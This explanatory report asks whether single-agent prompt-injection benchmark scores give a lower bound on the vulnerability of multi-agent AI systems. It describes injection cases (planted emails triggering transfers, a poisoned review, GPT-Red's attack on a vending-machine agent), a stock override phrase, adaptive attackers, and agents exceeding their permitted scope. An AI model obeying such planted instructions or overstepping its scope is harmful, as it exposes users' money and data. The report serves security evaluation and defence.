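# Do single-agent security benchmarks give a lower bound on the vulnerability of multi-agent systems?

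## What do single-agent security benchmarks measure, and what would a lower bound mean?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are functions that, for example, search an inbox, open a web page, edit a file or send money. The model works in a loop. It reads a request or a tool's output, decides on a next step, calls a tool, and adds the result to the text it will read on the next pass. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) describes this loop as perception, reasoning and action.

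Researchers measure the security of agents with benchmarks, standard collections of tasks and attacks. A typical benchmark tests a standalone agent, with no other agent supplying its input or using its output. The result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal as the test defines it. Developers increasingly build multi-agent systems, in which two or more agents exchange messages, share files or delegate work to one another.

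If a single-agent benchmark score were a lower bound, any system containing that agent would be at least as vulnerable as the score indicates. For example, if an agent alone falls for 5% of attacks, a system that contains it would fall for at least 5%. The argument for this is that everything that can go wrong with the agent alone can still go wrong in the system, and the connections between agents only add to the trouble. Whether this argument works depends on what the 5% measures, which is fairly narrow.

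### Injection and misuse

Most of these benchmarks concern prompt injection, in which text gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) likens it to phishing and gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer overnight email. An attacker has written one of the messages so that the agent will look for the user's bank statements and send them off. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that agents are vulnerable because a language model operates directly on text and has no formal way to separate instructions, such as the user's request, from data, such as the attacker's email.

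The bank-statement attack is an indirect injection because the injected text arrives in material the agent reads while working. In a direct injection, the text comes through the user's input and overrides the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model.

Misuse is a different problem, in which the user is the attacker and openly asks for something harmful, such as malware. The test is whether the agent refuses, and laboratories score it separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reports a refusal rate of 90.3% on 61 malicious coding requests, each run ten times. On an indirect injection benchmark in the same document, single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time. The two tests used different safeguards and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. But either failure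 rate, 9.7% for misuse or 0.1% for injection, could be cited as the model's vulnerability, and they differ about a hundredfold.

### One trial, from the request to the score

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for indirect injection. In one test case, a user asks an agent, through a health app, whether a dentist has good reviews. The app's review tool returns a review in the normal format, with a name, a rating and a comment, but the comment is an attacker's instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to book one, and fails if the agent just answers the user's question.

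In this test, Zhan and colleagues assume that the agent has made the correct tool call to look up the review, give it the poisoned result, and score what it does next. Skipping the lookup keeps the test simple and easy to run, but it makes the score conditional on the attacker's text having already reached the model.

The benchmark pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, which makes 1,054 cases. GPT-4 was vulnerable in 24% of them when it ran with ReAct prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning between tool calls. Adding a stock phrase that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions raised the figure to 47%. The same phrase lowered Claude-2's figure from 11.4% to 3.4%, so a "stronger" attack is only stronger against some targets. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for calling tools was vulnerable in about 7% of cases with or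 without the phrase. GPT-4's score in early 2024 therefore depended on both the attacker's wording and how the model was set up as an agent.

Some of the attacks took two steps, finding private data and then emailing it to the attacker, and Zhan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent did both. When they tested GPT-4 with ReAct prompting, nearly all the two-step attacks that failed did so at the first step. The agent completed that step 32.7% of the time and, once it had, completed the second 97.7% of the time, for an overall success rate of 31.9%.

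AgentDojo, from later in 2024, tests agents on complete tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote four simulated environments (an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank) with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and paired every task with every goal in its environment to get 629 cases. In the bank, for example, one user task is to pay a bill that the user has saved as a file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The agent has to find and open the right document itself. The attacker's text sits somewhere that an outsider could plausibly control and that the agent will need to read. Afterwards, one short program checks the state of the bank for a transfer to the attacker, and another checks whether the agent completed the user's task. They avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent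 might fool the judge too.

The results varied widely even for a single model. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel goal, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and also leak the user's details, never succeeded. The overall success rate was 47.7% when the attack addressed the model and the user by their correct names, and about 23% when either name was wrong. The paper's introduction puts the rate against the best-performing agents below 25%, which is hard to reconcile with 47.7% for one of the two best models in the study. This discrepancy is a reason to check which attack and model any headline number refers to.

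An attack success rate also depends on both whether the agent accepts the attacker's instruction and whether it is competent enough to carry it out. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, and suggested that weaker models were accepting the injected instruction but failing at the task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo lets researchers check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request and seeing whether it succeeds. The link between capability and vulnerability may have been specific to 2024, since few attacks now succeed against the strongest models. But the role of competence still matters for multi-agent systems, because an agent that fails at the attacker's task alone might be able to hand it to a more competent agent.

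### What laboratories report now

Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four of its environments. Laboratories, though, have moved to harder tests and now report more than one number. The Fable 5.1 card uses a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. Gray Swan ran public competitions in which people tried to hijack frontier models, and kept 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models, covering 37 scenarios.

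Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within one, ten and fifteen attempts. For Fable 5.1, the rates are 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0%. Anthropic also breaks them down by surface, the kind of environment in which the agent works. After fifteen attempts, the rate was 0.0% for tool use, 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for operating a computer through the screen. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust of the other developers' models, at 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most of those models fell between 24% and 53%.

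An earlier model's scores varied widely with the attack surface and the number of attempts. VentureBeat, reporting on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, said that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Through a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. These are all single-agent scores for one model, from fixed attacks or fixed budgets. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the target, may succeed more often.

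A "single-agent" benchmark can test more than one model. Fable 5.1's published score on the Gray Swan test describes a system of two models and some filters. When Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged a request, the system passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 23% of runs and in roughly half of the coding runs. Anthropic found no loss of robustness from this, and testing the system users will actually meet seems like the right choice.

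### Three agents and an inbox

Cai and colleagues describe the common layout of a multi-agent system, in which an orchestrator splits a task among sub-agents that each have their own tools and instructions and report back to it. The pattern of connections between agents is the system's topology. It is a star if every sub-agent communicates only with the orchestrator, a chain if each agent passes work to the next, and a mesh if all the agents communicate with each other.

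In their formal model, Cai and colleagues draw an arrow from each parent agent to the agents it creates, which yields a tree of command with the orchestrator at the root. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives every agent a role, a set of permitted tools and a trust boundary that defines which other agents may send it messages. Joining these boundaries gives a trust graph, which helps in tracing an attack because it shows which agents accept and act on input from which others. Its arrows can run against the chain of command, since an orchestrator also acts on the reports its sub-agents send back.

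For example, a system might have three agents. The email agent reads incoming mail and writes reports on it. The orchestrator takes requests from the user, reads the reports and assigns work. The payment agent can transfer money, and it accepts instructions only from the orchestrator. The user asks the system to go through the morning's mail and pay any bills that are due.

The topology is a star with the orchestrator in the middle, but for anything that arrives by email, the trust graph contains a chain from the outside sender to the email agent, then the orchestrator, then the payment agent. Suppose an attacker sends an email with planted text requesting a transfer to the attacker's account. The transfer happens only if the email agent includes the request in its report, the orchestrator treats it as a bill, and the payment agent carries out the order. Honest bills take the same route,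 so the designer cannot close it without blocking them too.

The natural comparison is a standalone agent that has both the inbox and the payment tool. There, the planted text has to mislead only one model, once. In the three-agent system, it has to remain after being restated twice, but each restatement also removes some of the signs that it came from a stranger. The payment agent receives the transfer request as an order from the orchestrator. It isn't obvious from the layout alone which effect should be larger.

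### The strict claim and the loose claim

People who call a single-agent score a lower bound may mean either of two things.

The *strict claim* is a comparison. Fix an attack $a$, such as the planted email, and fix the goal that counts as success, such as a transfer to the attacker. Then the multi-agent system's success rate is never below the standalone agent's:

$$p_{\text{system}}(a) \ge p_{\text{alone}}(a).$$

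This is what "lower bound" ordinarily means. Taken as a general rule, the claim covers every such attack and every such system, so one sound counterexample refutes it. It might still hold under extra conditions that probability theory can specify.

The *loose claim* is that single-agent tests miss some risks and so probably underestimate the true risk. Microsoft's statement that single-agent benchmarks miss network risks is an example, and it seems very likely to be true.

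The loose claim can be true when the strict claim is false, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose the planted email gets the standalone agent to pay the attacker in 20 of 100 trials, but the three-agent system pays in only 8 of 100, because the orchestrator usually asks the email agent for an invoice number and the attacker's message has none. Suppose also that the three agents share a file of approved payees, which the standalone agent never needed, and that an attacker who adds an entry to that file succeeds in 30 of 100 trials. The loose claim is then true because a test of the standalone agent could not have revealed the attack through the payee file, but the strict claim is false because the same email succeeds less often against the system than against the standalone agent.

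Which design is safer depends on the attacker. An attacker who can only send email succeeds more often against the standalone agent (20%) than against the three-agent system (8%). An attacker who can also reach the shared file will use it, which makes the three-agent system the more vulnerable design. The system is therefore at least as vulnerable as the standalone agent to the best available attack, but not to the email attack used in the benchmark, so the standalone score of 20% is not a lower bound on the system's score for that attack.

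Paul and Nandy tested 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, using three models that are now old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Injection through tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts, injection through messages between agents in 31%, and attacks on the orchestrator's coordination in 28%. Four of the six agents exceeded their permitted scope under at least one attack, even though their system prompts told them to reject unauthorized requests. For each kind of attack, Paul and Nandy reported the highest rate among the three models, which raises the figures.

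This is decent support for the loose claim. A standalone agent has no orchestrator to confuse and receives no messages from other agents, so a benchmark like InjecAgent doesn't test attacks that depend on either. But Paul and Nandy did not run the same attacks on a standalone agent with the same tools, so we can't tell whether 31% is higher or lower than the rate for a single agent. They do remark that their 19% success rate for *direct* injection agrees with Zhan and colleagues' InjecAgent results for single models, but that agreement means little because InjecAgent measured indirect injection on other tasks.

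Surveys of the field also support the loose claim. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of the agent under attack and by how long the attack takes. None of the benchmarks in the survey covered attacks that build up over several sessions, as when a document that an agent reads today corrupts its long-term memory and changes what it does weeks later. Chu did the sorting alone and says that the exact counts could shift a little, but the finding that no benchmark covers these attacks is fairly robust. This gap in the testing of standalone agents is a reason to distrust a low score, but we can't infer from it whether connecting the agent to others would make the attacks that the benchmarks do include more or less successful.

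Evidence for the strict claim has to come from a matched comparison, which tests a standalone agent and a multi-agent system with the same attack, model, tools and goal.

### Whose score is the bound?

Even a reader who accepts the strict claim has to choose which score is the lower bound. In the three-agent example, the developer might run the email agent on a small, cheap model, because it reads a lot of text, and the other two on a stronger one. Suppose the models' published injection scores are 15% and 1%. Neither is clearly the system's lower bound. The argument for 15% is that a system is as weak as its weakest member, but the email agent cannot make payments. Tested alone with its own tools, it would transfer money to the attacker in 0% of trials, and a lower bound of zero is true but useless. The argument for 1% is that the payment agent moves the money, but the attacker cannot email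 that agent, and the 1% came from trials in which the hostile text arrived directly from outside.

The kind of score matters as much as the choice of agent. The email agent reads text from strangers, so an indirect injection benchmark fits it reasonably well. The payment agent receives a plain instruction from the party it is supposed to obey, so it is more like a model whose user has asked for something harmful. A misuse score might be a better guide for the payment agent, though refusal tests use requests for things like malware, and an order to pay an invoice doesn't look harmful.

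A model can improve on one of these scores and get worse on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as its predecessor or better on every prompt injection test. But without the safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A developer who upgraded all three agents to it because of the injection results might end up with an email agent that resists injection better and a payment agent that complies with more malicious requests. The relevant score also depends on the surface. If the payment agent works by clicking through a bank's website, the figure for computer use applies. For Opus 4.6, the choice of surface changed the first-attempt figure from 0% to 17.8%.

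The least arbitrary candidate is the standalone agent from the earlier comparison, which has both the inbox and the payment tool. If the whole system runs on one model, that agent is well defined, and someone can build and attack it. If the system mixes a small model and a strong one, the agent could run on either, and the two versions would give different lower bounds. Anyone who cites a single-agent score as a lower bound for a mixed system should therefore name the model, the tools, the attack and the attacker's goal.

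## Is the score a lower bound even for the agent that was tested?

Suppose a developer takes the standalone agent with both the inbox and the payment tool, and it scores 5% on a benchmark. Even with no other agent involved, whether 5% is a lower bound for this agent depends on who attacks it and how the developer has set it up.

If the setup stays fixed, the answer is yes, almost by definition. A benchmark tries a sample of attacks $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and averages their success rates, and an average can't exceed the largest possible value:

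$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(a_i) \le \max_{a}\, p(a).$$

The right-hand side is the success rate of the best attack anyone could use on the same agent. So, apart from sampling error, the score is a lower bound on that rate. But the inequality doesn't show how far below that rate the score is. It also stops applying once someone changes the agent, for example by adding a filter, because that can lower every $p(a)$.

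### Attackers who revise

The attacks in a fixed set don't change in response to the defence. An attacker who reads the agent's replies can learn where the defence fails, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains. Attackers often automate this with a second language model that writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. This requires no access to the target's internals.

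Several defences that looked good against fixed attacks have failed against adaptive ones. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, for example with special delimiters, so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that researchers had generally designed and tested baseline defences such as spotlighting against static sets of hand-written injections. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an adaptive search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both spotlighting and sandwiching. Human contestants also found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

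*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an attacker that evolved its strategies over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks. The attacker's goal was to extract secrets planted in the prompt. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user received it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. A program can search a reply for a known secret, but a program that recognises a fraudulent invoice would be much harder to write.

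The best way to see how much the attacker matters is to keep the agent and the scenarios the same and change only the attacker. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 comes close to this. It reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the results for three models with extended thinking and without extra protection against injections:

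| Model | Older attacker: successful attempts | Older attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Treating 2.68% as an estimate of Opus 5's vulnerability would have understated it by a factor of more than 30. The ranking also changed, since Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much worse against the stronger one.

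The figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 partly measure Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety classifiers passed many of their requests to that model. In the test with the older attacker, the classifiers passed on 57% of the requests to Opus 5 and 95% of those to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. They passed on none of Sonnet 5's requests in that test, so its rise from 0.3% to 19.47% may be the better guide.

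Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive, since Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used for scoring. That's a good reason not to read 90.93% as the chance that a real attack succeeds. But the attacks that succeeded in the test do exist, and the older attacker found few of them.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has gone furthest in training a model to attack. In its July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company wrote that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring so well that the tests have little left to measure. Anthropic said the same month that Claude models had saturated most public benchmarks for prompt injection.

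GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defenders learn at the same time. In each training scenario, GPT-Red controls one part of the environment, such as a section of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email. It earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, such as a successful injection. The defenders earn theirs by resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they can't succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards. OpenAI used as much compute for this as for some of its largest post-training runs, and keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

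To test whether these skills carried over to new scenarios, OpenAI built a copy of the arena from Gray Swan's public competition. GPT-Red and human red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, independently proposed attacks on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. These percentages count scenarios rather than attempts, so they can't be compared with a per-attempt score such as 5%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts on either side, so some of the gap may reflect persistence more than skill.

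Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that the original competition measured an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. Dziemian and colleagues described their results that way because the contestants had unusually good information. They could read the conversation leading up to the injection, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But this information only gives an upper bound if nobody can use it better than the contestants did, and GPT-Red apparently could. The scoring was also strict, because in most scenarios an attack had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply. If the agent made the harmful tool call and then mentioned it to the user, the attack counted as a failure.

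OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a real vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated agent, whose tool calls it could observe. It then used the resulting attack on the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. This is a single case, and the simulation closely matched the real machine. But it weakens the argument that outsiders can't optimise against a deployment they don't control, because they can optimise against a close simulation instead.

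OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reports large gains. On OpenAI's hardest direct injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One family of attacks, in which the attacker supplies fake reasoning for the model to continue, had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now worked less than 10% of the time. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

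It's less clear how far this protection extends to other attackers. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% with fifteen. The fifteen-attempt figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, was 20.8%. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the two benchmarks differ in the kind of injection and the source of the attacks, but they suggest that the 0.05% figure is specific to one pairing of attacker and model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warned in 2025 that a model trained on known attacks may not resist new ones, even in the same scenario.

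### More than one try

An attacker can also improve the odds by trying again. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would almost guarantee a success, so the 63% suggests that the model resisted nearly every attack in some scenarios and failed quickly in others.

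A large public contest showed the same gap between an average attempt and a determined attacker. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Just over 62,000 of the attempts succeeded, or roughly one in thirty. But when researchers ran a selected subset of the attacks, ten queries were enough to bring the success rate close to 100% for most of the models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

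In the later competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so the participants as a group neither ran out of working attacks nor got noticeably better. But a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the average rate is a poor measure of what the best of them could do.

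Developers don't always report how attack success rises with repeated attempts. When VentureBeat compared safety documents in spring 2026, only Anthropic's did. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks arriving through connected apps, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

Anthropic points out that repeated attempts against one target may attract attention. But an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so each recipient sees only one attempt.

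### What a score of zero allows

Some tests now end with no successful attacks at all. Suppose that $n$ independent trials produce no successes. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of that happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. Zero successful attacks in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, because an agent with that rate would have none in 300 trials about one time in twenty.

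Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 environments, with ten attempts in each, and no attack succeeded when its strongest safeguards were on. If all 1,100 attempts are treated as independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 0.27%. At that rate, nearly three attacks a day would succeed against an agent facing 1,000 such attacks daily. But the ten attempts in one environment probably aren't independent. If they all succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 110 trials, and the limit rises to about 2.7%.

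The rule also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Anthropic's attacks came from testing an older model, Opus 4.7, so its result of zero successes does not cover attackers who adapt to the new model and its safeguards. More trials would not fix this. The software developer Willison (2026) made the same point about a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. By the $3/n$ rule, that puts the success rate of similar attempts below about 0.05%. Willison still advised against using such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because the failures offer "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

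In an earlier test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The same article notes that OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. A test of this size is too small to show whether the problem has been solved, even when no attack succeeds.

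### When the score is too high

A benchmark score can also be far above the risk in actual use, most obviously when the test leaves out safeguards. In Anthropic's browser test from July 2026, attacks on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.08% with them. One safeguard checks incoming material for injected instructions, and the other blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, a product whose customers always have at least the first safeguard switched on. No Cowork customer therefore uses the agent that scored 31.5%, and that score isn't a lower bound on the vulnerability of the agent they do use.

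The benefit of safeguards varies widely, so a developer can't assume a 400-fold reduction. For a browser agent based on Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported an attack success rate, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment, of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. VentureBeat reported that safeguards for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface lowered the chance of a breach within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Against the stronger Shade attacker, the filter on incoming material cut the attack success rate for Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios at least once.

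Scores also go out of date when developers harden a model. In the July browser test, the rate without safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. Developers can also patch a product between model releases. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used an automated attacker to find working exploits in its browser agent so that it could fix them before criminals used them. Last year's score for such a product may therefore be too high even for a single agent running the current version, which makes it an unreliable minimum for a multi-agent system built on that version.

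## When does the lower bound follow from probability?

Suppose a score is accurate and current, so that a particular attack succeeds against the standalone agent with probability $p$. The strict claim, that the same attack succeeds at least as often against the multi-agent system, follows from probability if the system meets four conditions:

1. The attack reaches an agent of the tested kind, with the same model, tools and instructions.
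2. That agent responds to the attack as it did alone.
3. Compromising that one agent is enough to cause the harm.
4. Nothing downstream, such as a filter or a person who approves payments, blocks the harm.

To see why, write $R$ for the event that the attack reaches the agent, $C$ for the event that the agent falls for it, and $H$ for the harm. The harm can come through this agent or by some other route, so

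$$P(H) \ge P(R)\,P(C \mid R)\,P(H \mid R, C).$$

If the attack always reaches the agent, $P(R)$ is 1. If the agent behaves as it did alone, $P(C \mid R)$ is $p$. If one compromised agent is enough to cause the harm and nothing blocks it, $P(H \mid R, C)$ is 1. Under these conditions, $P(H) \ge p$. $P(H)$ may exceed $p$ because other agents may add routes to the harm.

When the conditions hold only in part, the product of the probabilities is still a lower bound, but a smaller one. Suppose $p$ is 5%, the attack reaches the agent half the time, and harm follows in 60% of the cases where the agent falls for it. This route then contributes 1.5%. Other routes might still push the system's total risk above 5%, but showing that would require measuring them.

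The three-agent payment system doesn't meet the condition about reach. The standalone agent had both the inbox and the payment tool, but no agent in the system has both, so the system doesn't contain the kind of agent that was tested. The planted email could therefore succeed less often against the system. The condition can also fail in a system that contains the tested agent, if another agent reads the email first and leaves the planted text out of its summary. InjecAgent can't measure how often that happens, because it gives the planted text directly to the model.

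An agent may also behave differently in a group, where it has a different prompt and gets some of its input from other agents. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), an injection aimed at one robotic agent affected a second agent in 100% of trials with two agents and 60% with three. With only five trials, that drop could easily be due to chance, but probability theory gives no reason to expect the rate to stay fixed.

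Whether one compromised agent is enough depends on the attacker's goal. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group chat in which one agent revealed a secret and the other two did not repeat it. An attacker who could read the chat would need only that one agent, but an attacker who could see only an answer all three agreed on would get nothing.

A safeguard that acts after the agent can invalidate the lower bound only if the single-agent benchmark left it out. For example, if a bank's software blocks transfers to unknown accounts but the benchmark had no such rule, an attack could fool the agent as often as it did in the benchmark and still move no money.

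### Twenty agents or twenty attempts

Now suppose that $n$ agents all meet the four conditions, so that the harm happens if any one of them fails. If they fail independently, each resists with probability $1-p$ and all of them resist with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With one agent this is $p$, and it rises with every agent added. For $p = 2\%$ and $n = 20$, it is 33%.

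The same formula covers one target that faces $n$ independent attempts. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* also tested a system in which a root agent coordinated several sub-agents. One prompt never extracted sensitive information in five single-attempt trials, but it did in three of five trials when repeated up to 15 times in each. An independent chance of about 6% per attempt would give a 60% success rate over 15 attempts. It would also produce no successes in five single attempts about 73% of the time, so the five failures were not good evidence that the system was safe.

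In larger tests, the formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five different goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 would have been almost exactly 100%.

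The discrepancy arises because the average mixes easy goals with hard ones, as with the repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. In the extreme case of two goals, where every attempt at one succeeds and every attempt at the other fails, the average success rate is 50% after any number of attempts.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern in mathematics problems and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, it often shrank only as a power law, which is much slower, because some problems had success rates per attempt very close to zero.

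*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the variation in success rates between requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. If every attempt uses a new, randomly chosen request, the independence formula holds with the average success rate. If the attacker keeps trying the same request, success grows more slowly. For example, a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49 has an average of 2%, and the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts on the same request succeeds is $n/(49+n)$. That is 29% for 20 attempts and 80% for 200, whereas the independence formula gives 33% and 98%.

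Twenty copies of an agent that all read the same email are more like repeated attempts on one request than independent attempts on different requests, because the email either works against that model or doesn't. Using a published average success rate as $p$ in $1-(1-p)^n$ will therefore usually overstate the risk. The error can be small when the rates are low. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 0.4% of the time with one attempt, 3.6% with ten and 4.8% with fifteen. The formula gives 3.9% for ten attempts and 5.8% for fifteen.

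### Without independence

It's possible to bound the risk without assuming anything about how failures are related. If agent $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, and one failure is enough, then

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one fails}) \;\le\; \min\Bigl(1, \sum_i p_i\Bigr).$$

The lower limit holds because at least one agent fails whenever the most vulnerable one does. The upper limit holds because adding up the rates counts every occasion on which some agent fails, and counts it more than once if several fail together. For twenty agents at 2% each, the risk that at least one fails is 2% if they all fail on the same occasions, 33% if they fail independently, and 40% if no two ever fail together.

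Correlation between failures therefore doesn't refute the strict claim when one failure is enough to compromise the system. It can keep the risk at 2% instead of letting it rise to 33%, but it can't lower the risk below 2%.

Most evidence on how strongly models' failures correlate comes from ordinary mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Agents that use the same model and prompt probably share even more errors.

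An attacker can partly control how correlated the agents' failures are. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* found that a prompt that worked well on one agent was likely to work on others, and Gray Swan selected its benchmark attacks because they transferred between models. An attacker who needs several agents to fail at once can look for one text that works on all of them. If one failure is enough, the attacker can send each agent a different attack, which makes the failures less correlated and pushes the risk towards the upper limit.

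### When one failure isn't enough

Reliability engineers use a structure function to describe how component failures combine. It takes the state of each component, working or failed, and gives the state of the whole system. The formulas above assume an any-agent rule, under which the system fails if any agent fails. Under other rules, the lower bound may not hold.

Suppose a payment goes through only if three agents approve it, and an attack fools each of them 20% of the time. If they fail independently, the attack succeeds in $0.2^3$ of cases, or 0.8%. The single-agent rate is 25 times higher than this, so it isn't a lower bound. It is an upper bound, whatever the correlation, because the three agents can't all be fooled more often than any one of them is.

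A majority vote needs two failures out of three. With independent agents at 10% each, the system fails with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8\%.$$

Voting among three independent agents reduces the risk only when $p$ is below 50%. Above that, a majority is more likely to fail than a single agent. The stronger Shade attacker succeeded in about 91% of its attempts on Opus 5. If three independent voters each failed at that rate, the majority would fail about 98% of the time.

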